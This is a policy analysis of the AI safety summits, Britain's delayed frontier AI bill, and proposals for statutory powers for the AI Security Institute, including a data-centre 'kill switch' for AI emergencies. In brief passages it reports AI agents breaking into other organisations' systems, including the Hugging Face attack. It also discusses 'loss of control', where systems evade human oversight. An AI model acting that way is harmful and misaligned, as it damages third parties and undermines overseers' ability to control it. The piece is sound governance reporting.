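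The detailed wording also posed a problem for British campaigners. Several clauses give a role to a company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the United States government. The British institute could still receive models and information from these companies, but only if the company or the American government thought it appropriate.

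On the second day, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, including the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This might have become the most valuable result of the series, because companies would then have had thresholds to meet that they had not chosen themselves.

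### Paris

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. Anne Bouverot, who ran it for President Emmanuel Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A draft of the final statement, dated 30 January 2025, reached the AI policy publication Transformer about a week before the leaders met. It had a section on AI's energy use, plans for observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". It had no risk thresholds and no plan to develop them. The drafters only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

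Transformer's *Leaked* gathered reactions to the draft. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". An anonymous governance expert wanted governments to say they would prepare for the possibility that companies will build human-level AI within a few years. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British institute, found nothing concrete in the draft about technical research or government testing.

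Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, was less critical. The energy observatory matched some of the recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit, so people outside government had at least some effect on this text. He also thought the public interest platform was promising, but he wanted stronger international work against systemic risks. The consultation had influenced the parts of the agenda that France already favoured, and the researchers most concerned about loss of control had no comparable success.

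They also had very little time to change the wording. On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, officials asked member states' ambassadors to approve the statement as a non-binding instrument (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed the Paris summit's declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the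 Trump administration.

That explanation sounds a little like Miotti's complaint that the text ignored security. But British ministers offered no stronger wording in the statement the BBC quoted, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to tell exactly what they disagreed with. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, feared for Britain's credibility as a leader on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal and hoped it would help the country work closely with American partners. Bradley had given a similar reason beforehand, advising that Britain should consider staying out if the United States did.

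Safety campaigners lost no actual commitments when Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, because it contained so few. But the refusal showed them that the British government, which had started the summits, was no longer trying very hard to lead them. Within days, ministers had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

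The safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, reported a month later in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) that 12 companies had published one. By then 20 companies had signed the commitments, so at least eight were late. The commitments still had some effect, since only a handful of companies had such a policy at the time of Bletchley.

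Publishing a framework is easier than following one under commercial pressure. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google had signed the Seoul commitments, but it published no safety report. On 3 April the product's head told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and that the release was "experimental", but the company had made the model available to all its free users days earlier. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google did not answer when journalists asked whether the AI Security Institute had tested the model.

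The first model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model, came out 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a longer report, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

PauseAI's British branch saw a chance to hold Google to the commitments it had signed. Its volunteers emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the branch published a letter to the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

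Press reports counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI's page lists 63. They came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. Of the 63, 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, 22 in the House of Lords and only 14 in the House of Commons. The list was impressive for a tiny volunteer group, but it included a small part of the Commons, the chamber that decides whether a bill becomes law.

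Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", and that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 as part of its development process. It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. The institute's tests may have helped with later versions, but they could not have informed the decision to release the model.

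Whether Google broke the commitments depends on the clause. Clause I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google said it had done one. The clause mentions external evaluations only "as appropriate". In its own background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI therefore accuses the company of violating only the spirit of that clause.

The case against Google is stronger on clause VIII. Google had promised to explain how governments took part in assessing its models, but for five months it would not say whether the British government had assessed this one. The exception for commercial secrets is in clause VII and does not obviously extend to clause VIII. Google could answer that clause VIII sets no deadline and might require only a general description of its methods, not an account of every model. The clause's loose wording allows that defence,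 and PauseAI's three demands would have closed most of the gaps.

Other companies had done no better than Google, and some had done worse. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) notes that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. According to TIME, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had chosen Google partly because DeepMind is headquartered in London. That was a sensible choice for a campaign aimed at British politicians, though it made Google look like a special case.

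The letter did bring out some information that journalists had failed to get in April. Miller thought the episode mainly showed that "voluntary commitments are just not working", and he wanted regulation to replace them. The Seoul text had given campaigners a standard for judging a company publicly, but they had no regulator to complain to and could only use publicity.

### After Paris

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a turn from safety towards spreading and adopting the technology. The final declaration has a line about the importance of understanding security risks and favours "industry-led voluntary measures". Companies signed two new commitments, one on studying AI's impact and the other on testing models in more languages. The summit did not revive the severe-risk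 thresholds that 27 governments had promised in Seoul.

The groups behind the 2023 open letter also gained little. The Deccan Herald commentary *AI summit* points out that the declaration drops the human rights language used at all the earlier summits.

Britain and the United States both signed this time. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as evidence that the text suited AI companies. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to turn them into binding law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had said at the same summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

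The next summit in the series will take place in Geneva in 2027, the year in which Britain holds the presidency of the G20.

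## What became of Britain's promised frontier AI bill?

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By December 2026, after a change of prime minister, it had still not introduced a bill. Ministers had postponed the bill, widened its planned scope, and then stopped giving dates for it. They increasingly argued that Britain already regulated AI well enough.

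### The promise

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed no new law or dedicated AI regulator because they wanted to stay flexible and agile and to encourage innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Existing regulators would apply shared principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. Lord Harper, who had served in that government, still defended this approach in a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026*. He wanted regulators to weigh the principles against their duties on growth and innovation, and he opposed a single AI regulator.

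Another Conservative peer, Chris Holmes, thought his party's government had done too little. He introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in November 2023, as Computer Weekly's *Lord Holmes warns of increasingly ‘urgent’ need to regulate AI* recounts. The existing regulators would remain, but clause 1 would set up an AI Authority to monitor how well the whole regulatory system was working. *AI Regulation Report 2* (Holmes, 2025) explains that clause 2 would write the principles into law and oblige the Authority to have regard to them, and clause 6 would promote public engagement. Peers debated the bill at second reading on 22 March 2024, but it had not become law when Parliament dissolved for the election.

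Labour's manifesto promised to ensure safety by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes this as a promise to voters that the party has not kept.

The wording had already softened by the first King's Speech, two weeks after the election. The earlier promise was to introduce "binding regulation", but the government now said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, Holmes called this a single line that nodded towards AI almost imperceptibly.

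### Four missed dates

By Holmes's account, a draft bill was supposed to be ready at the end of 2024. It did not appear.

In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned to replace the promised bill with a "comprehensive" one in the next parliamentary session that would also cover copyright. *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes the original as a narrow bill on large language models like ChatGPT, which would have required companies to submit them to the AI Security Institute for testing. The government held it back to stay aligned with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging investment.

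Copyright was the most heated AI dispute in Westminster at the time. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush had opposed the government's plans to let companies train models on protected work unless the owner opted out. A comprehensive bill would let ministers settle these arguments in one place, but it also meant that rules for a handful of frontier developers would have to wait until the technology and music industries reached an agreement. The next parliamentary session did not begin until May 2026.

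Ministers had also led people to expect a public consultation in late 2025, but a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that according to rumour it would not come before the new year. Months after Kyle had promised a comprehensive bill, informed outsiders were again expecting a narrow one. The same witness expected the bill to do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

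Ministers' answers in Parliament became vaguer too. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was still committed to "further steps, where required", according to Hansard. In January a Labour peer asked for a timetable for the legislation the government had promised on superintelligence. The minister described the government's "proportionate, context-based approach" and gave no date.

Before the King's Speech of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that the speech was unlikely to include an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026*. The new session began without one. That month the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson asked Narayan in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" He answered that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75 per cent of its AI action plan, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

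The government had meanwhile said that more of its AI plans needed primary legislation, meaning an Act of Parliament. Holmes counted frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme to relax some rules so that companies can test new uses of AI.

### Growth, security and Washington

Narayan's 75 per cent figure referred to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, a programme to build computing capacity, spread AI through the economy and support British companies. In its response to the plan, the government agreed that regulation which "addresses risks and actively supports innovation" would encourage people to trust and adopt AI, and promised to set out its approach to regulation. Handley Gill, a consultancy that gave evidence to Parliament, found no mention of human rights in either document.

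A month later, just after the Paris summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute. Narayan, who took office that September, gave the reasons second-hand to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He said that AI increasingly affected national security and that the government wanted the institute to keep this in mind. He also thought the new name helped attract certain kinds of recruit.

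The Ada Lovelace Institute objected at the time because the new remit left out bias in AI systems. The language of security is less help to people whom automated systems treat unfairly, for example by refusing them a loan. ControlAI, by contrast, has used that language in the title of its bill and in its definition of superintelligence. This suits a group worried about extinction, because a government that has dropped "safety" from the name of its institute may still listen to a warning about national defence.

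Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests*. That access is voluntary, so ministers could lose it if they annoy the companies or the American government.

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, wrote in September 2026 that Britain's special access was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step with the United States". Nation.Cymru quoted his post in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. By then, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but Britain had not signed. Jones urged Burnham to sign and then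 broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it. Burnham wanted to assure President Trump that Britain was looking for a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and embracing AI without more guardrails.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute showed that the arrangement gave Britain little security. By October the institute had regained pre-release access to major American models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. Ministers can take this as proof that good relations work, but campaigners can reply that ministers had no way to insist on access in the meantime and that a law would give them one.

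### The case against a bill

Narayan argued to the human rights committee that existing data protection, equality and human rights law applies to AI as it does to any other technology, so a company cannot escape liability by blaming an algorithm. He preferred to start from a specific harm, check whether the law dealt with it, and fill any gap. He thought "static" regulation might suit AI badly because the technology changes so fast.

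He also saw a large overlap between growth and safety, because people adopt technology they trust, and he rejected the idea that the government had to choose between them. Ministers have used the same argument about trust to defend leaving the details to specialist regulators, each of which knows its own sector. But Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider a frontier law if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

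Like ministers, techUK favours the existing regulators, but the technology industry's other objections are more practical. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a briefing for businesses from the law firm Brabners, report a fear in the sector that too much regulation would stifle innovation. Developers keep updating AI after its release, so officials never have a final version to approve. The lawyers add that a single regulator covering every sector might understand none of them well, since AI raises different problems in a hospital than in a law firm.

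These are good objections to a comprehensive bill that requires prior approval for many products, but they are much weaker against the bill in Labour's manifesto, which would have affected only a few very large developers, most of them American. A British start-up building an appointment system on someone else's model would have had no paperwork to complete.

Business opinion is not uniform either. When Holmes launched a one-page case for legislation in February 2026, Erin Young of the Institute of Directors said that effective governance "isn't a brake pedal" but a way for boards to give their companies direction. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI complained to City AM that some companies tell governments regulation would crush innovation while also saying AI could destroy humanity.

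### Do the existing regulators cover a frontier developer?

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They can deal with many ordinary cases. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan is overseen by the financial regulator and must comply with data protection and equality law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

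A company that develops a powerful general model but sells nothing in a regulated sector is a much harder case. Suppose its next model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act outside its developers' control. The Information Commissioner could ask how the company had used personal data in training, but that has no bearing on either danger. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and the Competition and Markets Authority handles competition and consumer protection. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against search services, pornography sites and platforms where users interact. A victim could sue for compensation only after being injured. The AI Security Institute studies both dangers, but it can test the model only if the company agrees.

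Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan in February 2026 which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. Narayan gave the example of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions. Those conditions restrict organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, but they would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Narayan acknowledged that most other regulators check compliance after release. When Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, he answered that AI was much more like the internet.

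Narayan was then asked whether anyone had looked for the gaps systematically. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, reminded him that a Commons committee had requested an analysis in 2023. He said he had not seen a single study of that kind. He gave chatbots as an example of the government's approach. Some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and ministers have since taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring them under rules on illegal content. Narayan could not say whether regulators outside his own department's field had reviewed their gaps.

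The chatbot case shows that addressing harms one at a time can work once somebody has noticed the harm. This approach offers much weaker protection against a rare disaster, because the first clear evidence of a gap might be the disaster itself. Even for familiar harms, legislation often comes late. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in May that the AI Security Institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that a number of them were illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

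The claim that existing regulators suffice is therefore reasonable for most everyday uses of AI, but wrong when applied to frontier developers. A hospital or company remains liable for what it does with a model, but it usually cannot inspect how the developer built or tested it. A new Act would not completely close this gap, because so many of the developers are abroad.

### What advocates want in the bill

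Supporters of a British AI bill disagree about what it should do. LabourList's article argues for a law that bans the pursuit of superintelligence and sets up a regime to monitor development. Holmes wants a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused" law for AI in general, as he put it in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, backed him at the launch, warning that "wait and see" turns into whack-a-mole. Open Rights Group proposed an independent watchdog that could block deployments and require audits, including in the public sector, according to *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), MLex's summary of the group's report.

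| Proposal | What it would cover | Who would oversee it |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes's bill, November 2023 | AI across the economy | Existing regulators, with a new AI Authority to monitor the system |
| Labour's first plan, 2024 | Large language models from the leading developers | AI Security Institute, as tester |
| Open Rights Group, September 2026 | AI in general, including its use by the state | An independent authority accountable to Parliament |
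| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | The whole supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems | A single statutory oversight body |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Frontier AI, from training to release | A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most detailed case for a general law. It reported on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year. Its chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced ControlAI's bill six days earlier. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, he says no country has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose". The committee's main complaint was that British law applies mostly when someone puts AI to use, so responsibility falls on users rather than on the system's designers.

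Its proposed bill resembles the EU's AI Act. Low-risk systems would face few requirements, and the bill would ban some uses outright, including subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data. A system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy it. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks, in proportion to their role. People would have a right to know when AI significantly affected them, and an organisation could no longer satisfy the rules on automated decisions merely by having a human somewhere in the process.

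A single regulator would enforce all this. It could test systems, keep them off the market or have them withdrawn, punish companies, and order a remedy for an individual who could not afford to go to court, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee also wanted to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. The regulator would have to judge recruitment software as well as frontier models, so the objection that one body could not understand every sector has some force.

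The committee also recommended a ban on developing very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, that might evade human control. Its press announcement focused on discrimination, privacy and redress, and did not mention the ban. Even so, a cross-party human rights committee had backed ControlAI's central demand, in a document that also covered the concerns of digital-rights groups.

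A government spokesperson responded that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace and that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The statement did not promise a bill. A formal reply was due by 14 November.

### Autumn 2026

Ministers' language changed after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in an October speech, and he told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the accompanying announcement. The government was considering a duty to report serious incidents, but Polo pointed out that it might apply only to the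 victims, such as an electricity company, and not to the developer whose model had attacked them.

That duty might go into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Peers saw the same opportunity. Holmes tabled 48 amendments, and Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience to replace a patchwork of sector regulators, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government resisted a single regulator here too. Because ministers back the bill, it offers campaigners a better chance of an early change in the law, but it is too narrow to fulfil all of Labour's promise.

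In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The proposal is closer to the manifesto than the human rights committee's plan is, because it concentrates on frontier AI. It would also go well beyond testing by letting the regulator pause high-risk training.

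Burnham gave evidence to senior MPs on 30 November. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street added that the Budget had put another £500 million into a package that included frontier testing and cyber defences. It confirmed that the government would pass the cyber bill but did not announce an AI bill.

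Burnham's main hope is the Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 countries to sign at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The next King's Speech is also not expected before late 2027. Ministers can introduce a bill before then, but if they wait for the speech, as is usual, Parliament will not see a draft until more than three years after Labour's promise.

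## What powers do campaigners want for the AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute can tell a developer that its model is dangerous but cannot require the developer to act. Campaigners, peers and two parliamentary committees want to change that, though they disagree about how much power the institute itself should hold. There was no general AI bill to amend, so they spent much of 2026 trying to add their proposals to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with computer networks.

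### What the institute can do now

The institute is part of central government, and no Act of Parliament establishes it or defines its functions. It grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million, and then became a directorate of the technology department. Ministers changed its name and remit in 2025 without needing Parliament's consent. The technology department no longer exists, as Mondaq notes. The institute survived that reorganisation, but a future government could close it without Parliament's consent.

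In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan said the AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical experts, and ministers have since announced an extra £120 million for it. The money can pay for researchers and computing time, but it doesn't give the Institute access to unreleased models that developers don't want to share.

When Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release, the institute could ask the company to reconsider, but it had no power to demand the model or Anthropic's own test results, or to delay the launch. It has since regained access through negotiation. The Cabinet Office's announcement of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), says the latest evaluations followed work with developers and the US government.

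Narayan's speech contained a good argument for changing this, though he may not have intended it. He recalled that Parliament's early laws against child labour in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. The inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas the AI Security Institute has about 100 experts but no right of entry.

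### What would each power change?

The proposals range from confirming the institute's existence in an Act to giving a minister the power to switch off a data centre. Some would have made no difference in the Mythos 5.1 case.

| Power | Who has backed it | Effect in the Mythos 5.1 case |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory existence for the institute | Joint Committee on Human Rights | None, unless the Act also put duties on developers |
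| A legal right to test before release | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; Labour's first plan for a bill | Anthropic would have had to hand over the model |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; some peers and MPs, for cyber incidents | None before release |
| Power to stop a deployment | Both committees; Open Rights Group | A regulator could have held up the launch if it found a serious risk |
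| Emergency shutdown | ControlAI, Alex Sobel, Lord Clement-Jones | None, unless the model caused an emergency through a British data centre |

Establishing the institute in law is the easiest of these to grant. It would protect the institute from a minister who found its results inconvenient, and it would give Parliament a statute to which it could add powers later. On its own, it would not make a reluctant company cooperate.

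A right to test models would not settle what happens when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would have its proposed regulator decide. Some peers tried to use the cyber bill to give the institute more authority of its own.

### Would enforcement cost the institute its access?

The main objection to these powers is that companies cooperate with the institute because it cannot punish them. A developer that shows the institute an embarrassing weakness today risks very little. If the same officials could block its product next month, the developer's lawyers would want to vet every conversation, and the developer might hand over only what the law required. Much of what makes testing useful, such as an engineer's willingness to explain why a model behaves oddly, is hard to write into a statute.

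A developer could also respond by launching elsewhere first. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, written for UnHerd, points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding the security holes that attackers would exploit. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States.

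Those figures are weaker evidence against a law than they look. Britain's rate is 7 per cent without an AI act, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its delays. The EU has the most demanding AI law of the three, but its rate is only four percentage points higher. The figures also measure when the public gets a model, not when government testers do.

The usual answer to the worry about trust is to separate the institute from the regulator. This only partly addresses it, because companies would know that the regulator would act on the institute's evidence. Supporters of compulsory access can add that relying on goodwill has already failed once, over Mythos 5.1, when the institute had no enforcement powers for Anthropic to fear. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, takes a harder line in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He thinks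 Britain shouldn't need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

The objection is strongest against making the institute an enforcer and much weaker against a legal minimum of access, because a company that must provide a model for testing can still choose to share more.

### The cyber bill becomes an AI bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates 2018 rules that require essential services such as energy, water and health to protect their computer systems. Twelve regulators enforce the existing rules, each in its own sector, according to *Summary of the Bill*, a government explainer. The bill extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. An organisation must notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a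 fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, receives the same notifications.

As first drafted, the bill had no special rules for AI, and ministers did not want to add any. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, proposed in committee that organisations should report incidents involving AI. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and named no particular source of risk, so singling out AI would give it undue priority. Spencer withdrew the amendment.

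The July attack on Hugging Face gave peers a recent example of AI agents breaking into another company's systems before the bill reached detailed scrutiny in the Lords in September. Their amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), show several ways of fitting AI into a law that was not designed for it.

Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and Oxford engineering professor, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. According to Mondaq, his reasons stemmed from the Hugging Face attack. One amendment would require online services that rely on AI to follow guidance from the institute, as well as from the data protection regulator, when managing risks to their networks. It would bind businesses that use a model, but not the model's developer unless the developer also ran a regulated service.

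Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson in the Lords, targeted the developer more directly. They proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service, which covers search engines. This was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a clause means, in this case whether it already covers large language models and AI agents. Kidron also proposed an exception to the bill's broad exemption for small firms. The institute or the data protection regulator could bring a small company into scope if its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size, since an AI firm with a few dozen staff can supply software to thousands of other firms.

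Dido Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, focused on what happens after an incident. Her amendments would add a final report on the root cause and remedies, due a month after the 72-hour report. For digital services, the institute could also demand an interim update, with a deadline of up to 14 days. The first 72 hours are often too early to know why an AI agent did something, so the final report would probably be more useful to the institute.

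Peers tabled these amendments for Grand Committee, where they do not vote. An amendment passes there only if nobody objects, so its sponsor usually wants a ministerial promise or a better argument for the next stage.

### The "kill switch"

ControlAI's own contribution to the bill was a clause that Alex Sobel proposed in the Commons. It would allow regulations to give the technology secretary "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that the data centre used or deployed. Under the wording in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations "may" confer these powers, so the government could have accepted the clause without ever granting them.

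Eleven MPs supported the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They included Labour left-winger John McDonnell, former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Conservative MP Desmond Swayne. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. The government would have to give operators as much notice as it could, and operators could challenge a shutdown order in the High Court. After an emergency, a data centre could reopen only once it had reduced the risk and begun monitoring for incidents.

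Andrea Miotti said the power would help against a cyber attack launched from a British data centre, or a company developing superintelligence on British soil. The cyber attack is plausible, but the superintelligence case is far from current practice, since most of the leading developers work abroad, beyond the reach of a British minister's order. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident involving AI agents to unfold faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for, which would leave little time for operators' safeguards, such as notice or a court hearing. A data centre may also host a hospital's records on the same site as the rogue system, so switching off the whole building could itself do serious harm.

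The government did not endorse the plan. MPs voted on only three amendments when the Commons finished with the bill on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They rejected one that would have made ministers publish a strategy for reducing Britain's reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, which suggests that amendments without government support had little chance.

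Clement-Jones revived the proposal for a shutdown power in the Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it damaged national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but thought it solved only half the problem, because foreign suppliers could already cut Britain off. Boost has a commercial interest in promoting a British alternative, but he is right about where control lies. Ministers rejected the amendment. Their earlier argument for a technology-agnostic bill would count heavily against it, since a clause for shutting down AI systems singles out one technology more plainly than a reporting rule does.

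### The government's own clause

That argument held only until the October announcement, in which the Cabinet Office said the government would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including "loss of control", where an autonomous system evades human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could report near misses, and had asked the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Other parts of the package needed no law, including ministers' plan to extend two pilots that had used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

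A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own AI clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Eight months earlier, ministers had told Spencer that a reporting rule specific to AI did not belong in the bill.

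Accounts of the clause differ widely. Smith says it gives the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests themselves, and punish those that refuse. Jack Miller's LBC column, *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

Miller and Smith differ partly in emphasis, with Miller focusing on what triggers the power and Smith on whom it might reach. The bill lets regulators designate a "critical supplier" to an essential service. If an electricity company or a data centre relies on a particular model, Smith argues, the regulator could treat the model's developer as one of those suppliers, even if the developer is in California. Lord Ravensdale proposed an amendment to stop regulators from designating a supplier merely because one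 organisation depended on it, and to make them consider how easily customers could switch. Under this amendment, a developer with many customers in essential services might still qualify, but a smaller one would be much harder to designate.

The clause could therefore apply to foreign developers, but until ministers write the regulations, no company knows what it will have to disclose or whether anyone will test its models. The clause also depends on a cyber risk to an essential service. It may not cover a model that could help someone design a biological weapon, so it is no substitute for a general right to test models before release.

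Smith also complained that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The Lords added it to the bill. MPs debated it on 24 November, but when Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would capture, he said he might have to write to her.

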